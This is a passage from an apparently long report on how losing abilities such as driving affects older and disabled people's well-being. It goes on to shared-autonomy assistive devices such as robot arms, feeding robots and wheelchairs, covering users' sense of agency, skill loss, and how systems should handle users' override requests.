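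More recent studies have found similar links but have not established the cause. Liddle, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *The mental health outcomes of driving cessation for older people*, reviewed 42 papers and found links with anxiety and distress as well as depression. Cheng and Roque (2025), in *Hitting the Brakes*, studied thinking and memory in 8,769 older Americans. Stopping driving was associated with a 33.6% higher probability of cognitive impairment or dementia, and perceived support from family and friends explained almost none of the link. Cheng and Roque leave open whether stopping driving contributes to cognitive decline or results from it.

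### Illness as a rival explanation

Joan stopped driving because of her eyesight. Poor eyesight also makes it hard for her to read music and to recognise a friend across a room, and either difficulty could have lowered her spirits even if she had kept driving. Researchers call it confounding when a third factor like this causes both of the things they are comparing, and it can make giving up driving look more harmful than it is.

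Depression can also lead people to stop driving. Someone who is depressed may lose interest in going out, concentrate badly at the wheel and sell the car. Anstey, Windsor and colleagues, in *Predicting driving cessation over 5 years in older adults*, followed Australians aged 70 and over and found that psychological well-being and mental sharpness were better predictors of who would stop than physical health was. *Health Status and Driving Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* found that people with a diagnosis of depression were 3.64 times more likely to stop. Han and Hwang (2025), in *How Are They Different?*, studied 629 older Americans who were already limiting their driving. The 127 who stopped completely over the next four years had more depression and dementia than those who kept driving.

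Researchers can reduce both problems by following people over time. Fonda and colleagues interviewed the same people in three rounds and checked whether those who stopped driving between the first and second had worse depressive symptoms by the third. Depression that began after the second round can't have caused someone to stop driving before it. But a slow illness can make someone stop driving one year and become depressed the next, and adjusting for health at the start doesn't rule that out.

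The findings on death suggest that adjusting for health can miss a lot of illness. Chihuri and colleagues report one study in which non-drivers were four to six times as likely as drivers to die within three years, even after adjustment for health, eyesight and cognition. In another, non-drivers' risk of dying within five years was 68% higher. Giving up driving is unlikely to quadruple anyone's risk of dying, so some of the non-drivers were probably sicker than the researchers' measures showed. The same may be true of people in the depression studies.

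In Chitose, 48% of women who drove were satisfied with their lives, compared with 31% of women who had stopped and 29% of women who had never driven. The women who had never driven hadn't lost a licence, so the pain of losing one can't explain their lower satisfaction. Life without a car may be hard there, or non-drivers may differ from drivers in other ways, such as income.

Illness can also keep people at home directly. *Adherence to driving cessation advice given to patients with cognitive impairment* compared 68 patients who had stopped driving with 104 who still drove. Those who had stopped presumably needed other means of transport more, but they used fewer of them, perhaps because reading a bus timetable takes some of the same abilities as driving.

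The link between stopping driving and depression persists in studies that track which came first and adjust for health, so stopping probably does make some people more depressed. The true effect is probably smaller than an odds ratio of 1.91, but nobody knows by how much.

### Lifts do not replace control

Windsor, Anstey and colleagues (2007), in *The Role of Perceived Control in Explaining Depressive Symptoms*, tested whether a loss of control accounts for part of the harm. This is the Australian study with the averages of 8.52 and 6.33. Over two years, 53 participants stopped driving and 647 continued. Participants also answered questions about how much control they felt they had over their lives. That general belief differs from the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing and controlling a particular action.

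Depressive symptoms rose more among those who stopped driving, and a drop in their sense of control explained part of the difference. Researchers test for this by estimating the gap in symptoms between the two groups, then estimating it again with sense of control held constant. If the gap shrinks, stopping may affect mood partly by reducing people's sense of control. The method can't prove that here, because mood and control changed over the same two years and depressed people tend to feel they have little control. The sample of 53 is also small.

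Fonda and colleagues found that having a spouse who could drive them did not reduce former drivers' risk of worsening symptoms. The researchers had reasoned that these people should do better than other former drivers if the harm comes from lacking a ride.

Fonda's finding fits the idea that control matters. A woman whose husband drives her can get to the library, but she has to ask, and she has to go when it suits him. Chihuri and colleagues report that former drivers in interviews complain of losing spontaneity and having to plan everything ahead. However, the finding fits confounding by illness equally well. If heart failure led a woman to sell her car and also lowered her mood, a husband with a licence won't help with either. The finding is evidence against the explanation that former drivers simply lack rides, but we can't use it to choose among the other explanations.

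Rides from other people do seem to affect some outcomes. Chihuri and colleagues describe a study of 1,593 people in Salisbury, Maryland, in which former drivers entered long-term care at nearly five times the rate of drivers. Having no other driver in the house raised the rate by 72%, independently of whether the person drove. So a spouse who drives may help someone stay in her own home even if the rides do little for her mood. Liddle and colleagues list available transport, a sense of control, social engagement and the time since people stopped driving among the factors that affect how they cope.

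If control matters, how people stop driving should matter too. Choi, Mezuk and Rebok (2012), in *Voluntary and Involuntary Driving Cessation in Later Life*, studied 83 former drivers in Baltimore. Choi and colleagues had reported at a conference the year before that 69 said they had decided for themselves, 11 said a doctor or their family had decided, and 3 had stopped because of the licensing authority. But of the 69 who decided for themselves, 10 gave money trouble as a main reason, 10 cited anxiety about driving, and some no longer had a car.

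Choi and colleagues conclude that the line between stopping voluntarily and involuntarily is blurred. Olsaretti's account of voluntary choice helps explain why. A man who sells his car because he can't pay the insurance makes the decision himself, but by her account his choice isn't voluntary if he had no acceptable alternative. A survey that records only who decided will miss this. The Baltimore study also included no results on depression, so it can't show whether people who chose to stop felt better afterwards.

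Oxley and Charlton found that about 80% of former drivers who had made the decision to stop themselves were satisfied with their mobility, compared with about 65% of those for whom others had decided or shared in the decision. The study had so few former drivers that the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. In the Canadian study, former drivers who had run into difficulties with the licensing process before they stopped had 1.62 times other former drivers' odds of depression. Those who had felt nervous or intimidated while driving had 1.77 times the odds, though this may be as much because they were anxious people as because of the way they stopped.

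The evidence that control matters is suggestive, but each piece has another possible explanation. Designers still have reason not to assume that Joan will be content as long as something gets her to the church.

### Helping people through it

It would be unethical to make a random half of older drivers give up their cars, but researchers can randomly assign support to people who are stopping anyway. Illness should then be about equally common among those who get support and those who don't.

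ARIIA's *Ceasing to Drive*, a summary by an Australian aged-care research body, describes two such trials. In one, 47 people with dementia joined either a general dementia support group or a group about giving up driving. The leaders of the driving group helped members with practical problems and with their feelings about the loss. Depressive symptoms fell significantly in that group compared with the general one, and 74% of its members said the sessions had helped them cope with not driving. This suggests that support other than transport can relieve part of the harm. But the trial was small, and ARIIA does not say how large the improvement was.

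The other trial tested UQDRIVE, a group programme from the University of Queensland. *Improving outcomes of driving cessation for older people* (Gustafsson, Liddle and colleagues, 2009) explains that the team based the programme on interviews with more than 250 older drivers, former drivers, relatives and health professionals. The researchers randomly assigned people aged 60 and over, who had stopped driving or planned to, to the programme or to no intervention. They took measurements beforehand, straight afterwards and three months later.

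In a trial described by ARIIA, groups of 8 to 15 people without dementia met weekly for six weeks with a health professional and an older person who had already successfully given up driving. By the end, participants went out more, walked more and used public transport more often. Three months later, they were more satisfied with their transport and more confident about staying involved in their community. ARIIA says the trial did not directly measure mental health, so it can't show whether the extra outings improved participants' mood. ARIIA also warns that studies in this area often describe their programmes vaguely and use unvalidated questionnaires.

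In Oxley and Charlton's survey, 75% of women and 82% of men who still drove had made no plans for the day they would stop. Among the former drivers, 65% had stopped all at once. Some people elsewhere sign an advance directive for driving, which names someone they trust to tell them when it is time to stop.

Letting people keep driving to protect their mood would put others at risk. Chihuri and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Redelmeier and colleagues of patients whose doctors had warned them that they were medically unfit to drive. After the warnings, the annual rate of crash injuries among these patients fell by 45%. A replacement for driving is valuable partly because it makes such warnings easier to give and accept.

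### What a driverless ride can give back

Several services are already meant for people who can't drive. Shu and Woo describe Accessibili-D in Detroit, which offers free self-driving shuttle rides to residents who are disabled or at least 65, and goMARTI in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, a pilot that offers free on-demand rides in wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The launches show that companies can run such services, but Shu and Woo give no figures on whether the riders went out more, saw more people or felt better.

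Their paper is mostly about what the technology might do. They expect self-driving cars to bring isolated people back into group activities and to spare carers a lot of driving. They also imagine cars that detect a passenger's low mood and offer a robotic animal for comfort. These are proposals rather than results. Scott Young's praise for Waymo is better evidence because he has presumably met the blind clients he described, but they had chosen to ride and Waymo chose to quote him. An ordinary health survey would include hardly any riders, because so few older Americans have tried a driverless car.

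In the meantime, studies of people who stopped driving give some idea of what to expect. Transport is the easiest of Joan's losses to replace. Where the cars run and she can afford them, they take her to choir, which may also protect her mental health. ANZMH's *Depression and driving cessation in older women* reports on 4,075 Australian women aged 76 to 87. Those who stopped driving generally had poorer mental health, but those who stayed socially active kept good mental health. Healthier women find it easier to stay active, so their health may explain part of that difference.

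The taxi also gives Joan back some control. She can decide at six o'clock to go out at seven, without asking Martin or feeling like a nuisance. In that respect it may help her more than a husband with a licence would. The company still decides other things for her, such as which side of the car park she gets out on. If Windsor and colleagues are right about control, those decisions could affect her well-being as well as her convenience.

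Her standing is the hardest to restore. The taxi doesn't make her a driver again, and a passenger who loved driving will still miss it. But she also lost some of her usefulness to other people, and the taxi can help with that. If the service lets her add stops, she can collect her two fellow singers as she used to. The 79-year-old who dislikes driving in the dark might be glad of a lift from her.

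A direct test would give free driverless rides for a year to a random half of a group of former drivers, and measure outings, sense of control and depressive symptoms in both halves. If the riders went out more but felt no better, that would suggest lack of transport was the smaller part of the problem. If they felt better only when they could choose their own routes and stops, designers would have good reason to offer those choices.

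### Other lost abilities

The distinction between getting something done, controlling how it happens and keeping one's standing applies well beyond driving. A man who can no longer lift a spoon needs food, but he may also want to choose the next mouthful and to eat with his family without someone wiping his chin. By analogy, Fonda's finding about spouses suggests that a wife who feeds him kindly may not make up for everything he has lost, though a study of meals could have different results.

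The sizes of these effects don't apply to losing the ability to feed oneself. Driving requires a licence, and an official or a doctor can declare a person unfit for it, which makes the end of driving an unusually public judgment of their competence. Bad driving can also kill strangers, while difficulty using a fork mostly endangers the person eating. Plenty of adults have never driven, but nearly everyone has fed themselves since early childhood, so losing that ability may hurt more.

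Someone who has never been able to walk has no earlier way of getting about to remember or miss, and she may regard her powered wheelchair simply as how she moves. We can learn little about her from the research on former drivers, although people can be worse off without an ability they never had, as the never-drivers in Chitose were.

Medicines may be the weakest parallel to driving. Joan never took pride in remembering her tablets, and she probably lost little by handing that job to the assistant. But being checked on could hurt. If Martin rings every evening to ask whether she has taken them, she may mind the question more than missing a dose.

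## Having control and feeling in control

Joan pushes her wheelchair's joystick toward the kitchen. Her aim is slightly off, so the software shifts the chair a few centimetres to the left and it clears the door frame. Joan thinks she steered well. Her actual control over the movement, her feeling of control, and her ability to get through the door if the software failed can differ, and a designer who looks after only one of them may damage the others.

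A person has actual control over something to the extent that it would have turned out differently if she had acted differently. Joan controls where her taxi goes, because it would have driven to the library if she had asked, but she doesn't control its route. A person's sense of agency is her experience of causing and controlling what happens, and it can be mistaken in either direction. Someone who presses the button at a pedestrian crossing just before the lights were due to change may feel that she changed them. Someone whose wheelchair joystick works with a two-second delay may feel that she isn't steering, even though the chair carries out every command. Retained ability is what a person can still do without the system's help, and it may change only over months or years.

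### Where the feeling comes from

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) applies the comparator model, one of the main theories of the sense of agency, to robot arms. In this model, a person who acts expects a certain result and compares it with what she perceives. If the two match, she feels that she caused the result, and a noticeable mismatch weakens that feeling. If Joan pushes the stick forward and the chair veers left around a footstool she hadn't seen, she will probably feel for a moment that she is not the one driving.

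The model covers only part of the experience. Psychologists separate the immediate feeling of agency from the judgment of agency, a person's considered view of who or what caused something. Once Joan notices the footstool, she may judge that the chair did what she would have done herself. Researchers measure the judgment with questionnaires. They measure the feeling by asking people to estimate the delay between an action and its effect, because people tend to underestimate the delay when they caused the effect themselves.

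### How the commands combine

Shared-autonomy systems often combine the machine's command and the user's by taking a weighted average:

output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

The weight α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the user does all the steering, and at 1 the machine does. Each command is a direction and a speed, which two numbers can represent, one for movement to the right and one for movement forward.

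Suppose the user points forward, (0, 1), and the robot points right, (1, 0), at the same speed. If α is 0.25, the output is (0.25, 0.75), which is mostly forward and slightly right. Collier and colleagues measure the departure from the user's command as the angle between the command and the output. In this example, the tangent of that angle is α / (1 − α), which is one third, so the angle is about 18 degrees.

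| α | Output (right, forward) | Angle from the user's command | Angle if the robot had pointed only 20° to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0° | 0° |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.75) | 18° | 5° |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 45° | 10° |
| 0.75 | (0.75, 0.25) | 72° | 15° |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 90° | 20° |

The last column shows why α alone poorly predicts how much control a user will feel she has lost. If her input and the machine's nearly match, even a high α barely changes the direction of travel. Under the comparator model, she should then feel in control even though the machine does most of the steering.

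Measuring agency by the angle between the joystick command and the arm's movement assumes that the command is what the person meant, which is a problem for disabled users. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the controls available to people with motor impairments as noisy, tiring and limited in how much they can convey. If a man's hand shakes, software that smooths out the tremor will often move the arm at a wide angle to his command and still bring it closer to where he wanted it. His measured agency would then fall, even though he may feel more in control.

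Averaging can also cause a collision. If a glass stands between a robot arm and a plate, and the user steers left around it while the software steers right, the average goes straight into the glass. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that blending can fail badly even when either command would have succeeded alone, because nothing checks the combined action.

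Many systems set α according to how confident the software is about what the user is reaching for. In a feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, such a system took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and helped for only 31% of the time. Their alternative starts with movements that would be useful for any of the likely targets, such as tilting the fork and bringing it near all the pieces of food. Users preferred the alternative for feeding but showed no clear preference when simply grasping an object.

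### A dial for the amount of help

Collier and colleagues tested the effect of α on 24 people, who used a joystick to guide a robot arm toward a can of tomato paste. The software had the can's location and always steered straight toward it. Participants tried five levels of α without knowing which one they had. After each, they rated four statements, such as one that the arm had moved as if obeying their will. Ratings on all four fell as α rose. The statistical tests suggest that they fell mainly in the middle of the range, which is also where the angle in the worked example grows fastest.

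Even at an α of 1, the participants kept some actual control. The arm moved only while they were using the joystick, which also set its speed. But they could not decide where it moved, and their sense of agency still dropped.

Participants also reported more agency when the arm took longer, less efficient paths, with a correlation of 0.52. Collier and colleagues read this as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. But a high α both shortens the path and takes steering away from the user, so shorter paths would go with lower agency even if path length had no effect on how people felt. The result doesn't justify making a robot less efficient on purpose. In some trials with a high α, the path was close to the shortest possible and the agency score stayed above neutral.

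In the second half of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial while picking up a water bottle or lifting a golf ball off a tee. In 53.6% of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5. The dial started at 0.5 every time, and in two thirds of trials the setting never changed during the reach, so this may not reflect a preference for equal shares. Collier and colleagues accept that the starting point may have biased people, and they suspect that working a dial while steering was too much trouble. Among the trials away from the middle, about 20% were around full assistance and about 5% had none. Participants had been told to take as long as they liked, so a good number apparently wanted the help even if it meant less agency.

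The starting level of help would matter at least as much for Joan. If she has trouble finding a setting on a small screen, she will probably live with whatever level the chair's maker chose. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjusted the assistance themselves, and all of them settled on a level they were content with. According to Collier and colleagues, the participants chose settings that performed worse than the best one available, even after trying it.

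Collier and colleagues recruited from the general population, and more than half of their participants were aged 18 to 24. They say that their findings do not apply directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently. A student who loses control of the robot arm can still pick up the golf ball by hand, an option that a disabled user may not have.

### Robot arms and disabled users

Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010) ran the best-known study of robot arms with disabled users, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*. Ten people with spinal cord injuries used an arm for one or two hours a week for three weeks. One randomly assigned group clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm fetched it. The other group steered the gripper, commanding each movement and rotation. The automatic mode took much less effort, but the people who steered were slightly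 more satisfied, scoring 2.19 against 2.00 on a scale from −3 to +3.

Chance could easily produce that gap between two such small groups, and no participant tried both modes. Scores on the self-esteem part of the scale were even higher in the automatic group, at 1.90 compared with 1.70. In that group, people who needed more clicks to finish the task were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while in the manual group the link was weak (−0.30). When the automatic mode worked at its best, the two groups were about equally satisfied. People seem to forgive their own mistakes more readily than a machine's, though this too is based on a handful of users.

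Behal, who worked on that study, later offered an explanation with Rupp in *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022). They argue that everyone needs to make their own choices and to succeed at things that are hard. People without impairments have plenty of ways to do both, so they gladly hand a chore to a robot. Someone who can't use her arms has fewer, and steering the robot may be one of them. If the robot does everything, it may seem to her like one more carer doing her work for her.

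In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) found a stronger preference for steering. At a sports event for disabled US veterans, ten wheelchair users made popcorn with a robot arm. The task took about five and a half minutes on average when ready-made software routines handled the fine movements, and nearly sixteen with the joystick alone. Participants switched control modes about 17 times with the routines and 165 times without them. Seven of the ten still liked the joystick best. One said it made him feel more independent because, although the robot's hand did the work, "my hand is on the joystick".

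The other three preferred a third arrangement, in which they steered and could ask for help at any point. A researcher sat beside them and openly played the part of the software. People asked for help when they were tired, couldn't see the gripper properly, or worried about spilling. Several who chose the joystick also liked the idea of automation as a backup on bad days.

These ten people could use their arms fairly well. Their median score on a questionnaire about arm and hand function was 83 out of 128, compared with 5 among people who own such robot arms. Seven needed little or no help to feed themselves. For them the robot was an optional challenge, so they were not dependent users. They also came from a competitive group, and they all tried the software routines before the joystick, which may have biased the result.

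People who can do less for themselves may value control differently. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, had ten people with mobility impairments try a feeding robot in the laboratory, and eight more watch videos of it online. In one version, the user chose how the fork should pick up the food, how it should approach the mouth, and when. In the others, the software made one of those decisions. They found no significant preference for more autonomy or for less, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real one.

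Even the version with the least autonomy planned and carried out every movement itself. One participant, who had used a robot arm with no such help, said getting a single piece of fruit to his mouth with it took about 45 minutes, compared with an average of a minute and a half in the study. Another, who was paralysed from the neck down, disliked going step by step. He wanted to give "one command" and have the robot decide everything else except its speed. The six participants with the most severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about control and effort. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with milder limitations expected more of the robot.

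The review *Acceptance of Assistive Technology by Users with Motor Disabilities* describes a similar pattern with another robot. People with injuries higher up the spinal cord, which usually leave less movement, were more satisfied with how it helped them drink than people with lower injuries. These small studies suggest that people who can still do part of a task care more about doing it themselves, while those who can do almost none of it care more about getting it done the way they want.

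### Ten meals at home

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a feeding robot outside the laboratory. The team designed the robot with two community researchers, both paralysed by spinal cord injuries, one of whom died before the home trial. The user runs the robot from a web page on her own phone or tablet. She taps the piece of food she wants, and the robot picks it up and brings it to her mouth. She can pause the robot at any time and choose what it does next, or steer the arm directly.

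Five users and the surviving community researcher each ate a meal with the robot in an office, conference room or cafeteria. A typical bite took between one minute and nearly two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Even so, users rated the robot above human carers for getting the next bite when they wanted it and for feeling independent. One man, who already had a way of feeding himself that did much of what the robot did, gave it the lowest possible grade for usability.

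The community researcher then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. It often needed his help, and it picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself in only half of the meals. When poor lighting interfered with the face detection, he didn't want the fork to approach his eyes unsupervised, so he steered it himself. That took many commands until he found a resting position from which a single button press would bring the fork to his mouth. He described it as "weirdly empowering" to eat what he chose without getting frustrated, even if it took three times as long.

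He did not want control over everything. When the team showed him how to adjust the robot's map of nearby obstacles, he asked them to automate it completely. He had also hoped to eat while working, but he had to keep watching the robot. His experience is valuable because he used the robot for real meals, in bed and in his wheelchair, and things went wrong. But he helped design it and is an author of the paper, and the researchers were in his home throughout.

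He valued being able to step in when the robot failed, without having to steer every bite. This kind of control is different from a fixed value of α. A system could do nearly all the work on a good day and still leave its user with a lot of actual control, if she can stop it, redirect it or take over when she needs to.

### When automation helps people feel in control

Automation doesn't always reduce the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues list four earlier studies in which people felt more in control with more automation. In one, by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura, people credited themselves with improvements that came from the assistance, even though they knew they were being assisted.

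The comparator model can accommodate this if people form expectations about results as well as movements. A woman reaching for a cup expects her hand to move a certain way and expects to end up holding the cup. If she would otherwise have knocked it over, help that changes her hand's path but secures the cup creates a mismatch in movement and prevents one in the result, so she may well feel more in control with the help than without it. This could explain why help lowered agency in Collier's experiment, where most people could have reached the can anyway.

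In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) studied robots that need no commands. One feeding robot works with glasses that detect chewing, speech and head movements. It waits while the user is chewing or talking and brings the next bite when she seems ready. Another monitors the user's face for signs of discomfort and adjusts its speed and how close it comes. Among comments about control, 11 of 15 on the first robot and 13 of 15 on the second described feeling in control when the robot responded to the person. People testing the second robot noticed when it adapted to them, though they didn't know in advance which version would.

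Despite the title, these users had some actual control, since the robot would have moved differently if they had gone on chewing. But they controlled only a narrow range of things, and their control depended on the sensors. One participant had to stay alert because the glasses sometimes missed that he was still chewing. Only 2 of the 43 people in the two studies had motor impairments, so it is unclear how well the approach suits someone whose chewing or facial movements are unusual.

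Who gives the instructions may matter more than how much the machine does. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 people aged 18 to 34 and asked how much agency they would feel with each. On a five-point scale, their statistical model gives these scores:

| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
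| It acts by itself, as the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it remotely | 1.4 |

The robot the user had taught scored a full point higher than the one the manufacturer had programmed, although both acted by themselves. For people who trusted the hired operator, the predicted score for that robot rose to 2.6. Participants also wanted more control as the stakes rose. They were happy to let a robot water the plants, but most wanted to steer it themselves when it fetched medicines or made a snack for a child with allergies.

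Nobody in this survey used a robot, and its young participants were imagining chores they could do themselves. Their answers are judgments of agency, made without any movement to compare against an expectation. Still, they raise the possibility that Joan feels less in charge of her reminders because Martin set them up, even if they go off exactly when she would have chosen. Taking ten minutes to choose the times with her might help more than giving her a more capable assistant.

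### A dial that changes nothing

Suppose a wheelchair maker reads this research and adds a dial marked "more help" and "less help", but doesn't connect it to anything. The chair steers well, so it usually goes where Joan wants. She turns the dial down on good days and up on bad ones, and says in a survey that she feels fully in charge. The dial has increased her sense of agency without giving her any more control.

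The dial's illusion of control might do Joan some good, since Windsor and colleagues linked a falling sense of control to worsening depressive symptoms. The dial is also cheap, and she can't turn it to a dangerous setting. Other methods might produce similar feelings without a dial. *Breathe with Me* (2025) suggests that synchronising a robot with signals from the user's body could strengthen her sense that it is part of her, even when she isn't directly controlling it.

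The dial causes problems when Joan wants the chair to behave differently. She turns it down to get right up to a friend's table, but the chair still stops half a metre short. She turns it up before entering a crowded shop and drives faster, relying on extra braking that doesn't exist. If she then hits someone, she may blame herself for choosing the wrong setting. She is also less likely to complain that the chair stops too early, because she thinks she can fix that herself. She would surely object if she found out that the dial did nothing, which is a good sign that it fails to give her what she has reason to want.

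A real dial can have the opposite fault of giving users control that they can't feel. Collier's participants could usually notice a change in α of 0.2 but not one of 0.1, so Joan probably wouldn't notice if a dial moved α from 0.5 to 0.6. She might conclude that the dial was broken and stop using it.

A questionnaire about agency can't distinguish the fake dial from a working one. An engineer can, by giving the same joystick commands at different dial settings and measuring whether the chair's path changes. Designers need both kinds of test. If some settings would be unsafe near a staircase, the chair can show that the dial is locked there. This reduces Joan's feeling of control a little but leaves her with an accurate idea of what she can do.

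### Whether doing less erodes skill

Joan has a practical reason to care about the abilities she still has. She can use driverless taxis because she can walk from the kerb with a stick. If she took the powered wheelchair everywhere and her walking got worse as a result, she might no longer be able to use the taxis. A system that someone uses for convenience could therefore make them dependent on it, by weakening the ability that realistically let them opt out.

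Researchers can't easily tell whether this happens. People tend to hand over more of a task as an illness progresses, so heavier use and declining ability would go together even if the help did no harm. To find out, researchers would have to test people with the device switched off, before and after months of use, and compare them with similar people who got less help. None of the robot-arm and feeding studies above did this.

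Research on rehabilitation robots offers some clues, though these robots are meant to train a limb rather than replace it. *A comparison of the effects and usability of two exoskeletal robots* describes a pilot trial with stroke patients. Those whose device gave no powered help put more effort into moving the arm and felt a sense of achievement. Some patients with powered help found that it made their movements smoother but sometimes worked against the movement they intended. If people need effort to maintain a skill, too much help could be a problem.

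But help doesn't necessarily make people slack off. In *The effects of powered ankle-foot orthoses on joint kinematics and muscle activation*, people with partial spinal cord injuries pushed off better when walking with powered ankle braces, without large drops in their own muscle activity. The researchers measured this in one session, after a single training session, and a habit of relying on the brace could take much longer to form. Some therapy robots help only as much as the patient needs, to keep the patient working. When Frullo, Elinger and colleagues (2017) set out to test one in *Effects of Assist-As-Needed Upper Extremity Robotic Therapy after Incomplete Spinal Cord Injury*, they noted that it was still unclear which type of robot therapy works after such injuries.

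Some people have little skill left to lose. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* describes 15 people with profound motor impairments who took a standard test of arm function. Their median score was 3 out of 57 with their own arms and 17 when they operated a robot remotely. Limiting the robot's help to preserve their arm skills would deprive them of a great deal and protect almost nothing. The same is true of Joan's driving, since practice can't bring back her sight.

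The evidence is a little better on skill at operating the device. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen et al., 2012), the fuller account of the spinal cord study, reports that people who steered the arm by hand got markedly faster over three weeks and needed fewer commands. By the end they took about as long as the automatic group, which became more consistent but had no comparable practice at steering. People therefore gain skill by steering, and they seem likely to lose such a new skill when they stop, though the study doesn't show this.

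That skill matters when automation fails. The man who ate ten meals at home could save a bite because he knew how to move the arm himself. One of the veterans liked having the computer's help partly because he had already done the task without it and knew he could fix things. A user who takes over only when the software fails will have had little practice for the hardest situations.

Practice also takes time and energy, which people can reasonably decide to use elsewhere. A man who tires after ten minutes of steering a fork may prefer to talk to his family over dinner. Designers can make practice easier for those who want it. Joan's chair could offer a setting with less steering help, but with the collision brake still on, for the empty church hall before choir. It could return to full help in the shopping centre. To help her practise remembering, an assistant could sometimes prompt her to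 recall an answer before giving it.

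## When the user wants to overrule the system

Joan is driving her wheelchair up to a friend's café table when it stops half a metre short, so she presses a button to make it go closer. This is an override request, as is telling the taxi to pull over, changing its destination mid-ride, or asking the assistant never to mention tablets again. Always obeying would be right for some of these requests and dangerous for others, so it helps to sort them by what the user is asking for.

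### Four kinds of request

A request to stop is usually the easiest to grant, because standing still seldom hurts anyone and Joan can start again a minute later. In some places, though, stopping immediately is unsafe. A taxi in the middle lane of a freeway has to reach the shoulder first, and a wheelchair halfway across a road should get to the kerb. The system should then stop at the first safe point and tell her at once that it will, because otherwise she can't tell a delayed stop from an ignored request.

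Changing the goal is nearly as easy, because Joan is the best judge of where she wants to go. Suppose she asks the taxi for the street where she lived ten years ago. She may have muddled the address, or she may be visiting an old neighbour. The car can ask her to confirm the address, which takes a few seconds, and if she says yes, it should go. She can reverse most mistaken trips by taking another ride, but not if her phone is dead and the car has left her outside an empty house in Phoenix in July.

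A harder case is a user who wants to go on despite a warning. Suppose the system warns Joan of a step ahead. She may think the warning is wrong because the "step" is only a dark floor tile, and a better look at the floor could settle that. Or she may agree that there is a danger but think going on is worth the risk. The system can then be right about the facts and still lack a good reason to stop her.

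Switching a protection off for good is the hardest request to grant, because it covers situations that haven't come up yet. Joan can judge the table in front of her, but not every kerb she will come to next year, and she may forget that the protection is off. A short override avoids this. The override button on LUCI, the add-on sensor kit, works for 20 seconds at a time, according to Mobility Management. *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving* (Loke, Goh and colleagues) describes a steering aid built on top of LUCI. Each test user could choose whether the off button paused the aid for 30 seconds or kept it off until they pressed the button again. Leaving the steering aid off is easier to justify, because LUCI's braking still works without it.

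People can also have good reasons to want a lasting off switch for the braking. Someone with weak hands whose chair stops for no reason at her front door every day may find it exhausting to keep pressing a button. She doesn't need an immediate answer, so she can make the request at home, try the change for a week, and perhaps limit it to her hallway, with a light on the armrest to show that the braking is off.

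Danger to other people matters most in deciding whether to grant any of these requests, because they haven't agreed to the risk. Another consideration is whether the user could undo the result. A scraped table leg is soon forgotten, but an 81-year-old who breaks a hip may never walk properly again.

The system's chance of being wrong also varies a lot. LUCI's maker lists ordinary reasons to press the button, such as pushing a door open with the footplate or wedging the chair against something before moving to another seat. In these cases the obstacle is real, but the user means to touch it. The system can also fail to stop the chair in time. Mobility Management reports that in the maker's own tests, LUCI brought the chair to a complete stop before contact in about 95% of attempts to hit a stationary object that it had detected.

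The last consideration is how well the user understands the particular risk at the moment she asks. Joan may forget what she had for lunch and still know perfectly well that a wheelchair can tip over on a steep ramp.

### Chairs that stop, steer or drive themselves

A diagnosis is little evidence of who is right in a particular disagreement. In *Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Viswanathan, Little and colleagues tested a wheelchair that stopped before obstacles, blocked further movement toward them and gave spoken directions. Six care-home residents aged 66 to 97 drove it through a maze of foam boards, eight times with the help on and eight times with it off. All six had fewer collisions with the help. The oldest, whose sight was very poor, went from 8 collisions per run to 1.4.

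The spoken directions were sometimes wrong, and residents noticed. When the system seemed to guide the 97-year-old toward an obstacle hidden from its camera, she said "no sense!" and rightly disobeyed. She had scored 15 out of 30 on a standard screening test for cognitive impairment. A man with the same score followed the directions when he was unsure of the way and ignored wrong ones when he was confident.

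The stops frustrated people more. The same man complained that the chair wasn't going where he told it to. A woman who rarely hit anything saw no need for the protection, but appreciated hearing why the chair had stopped. Some residents found the stops confusing and took longer to finish the course.

The team then compared stopping with other kinds of help in a study of ten residents, aged 62 to 98, from three care homes in British Columbia. All had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. An operator who kept out of the residents' way simulated the automation with a wireless joystick, so the researchers could test three control modes without building them. The researchers told residents about the operator before each session, but several still talked as if the chair were acting by itself.

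In the stopping mode, the chair slowed within 60 cm of an obstacle and stopped at 30 cm. With steering correction, it turned away from the obstacle at 30 cm and usually kept moving. In automatic mode, it drove the whole route, and the resident could only stop it. Each resident did five tasks, such as parking under a table and getting in and out of a lift, three times in each mode, for 45 trials each. They ranked the modes after each task, which gave 50 rankings in total.

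| Modes compared | Preferred the one named first | Preferred the other | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering correction and stopping | 28 | 9 | 13 |
| Steering correction and automatic | 26 | 17 | 7 |
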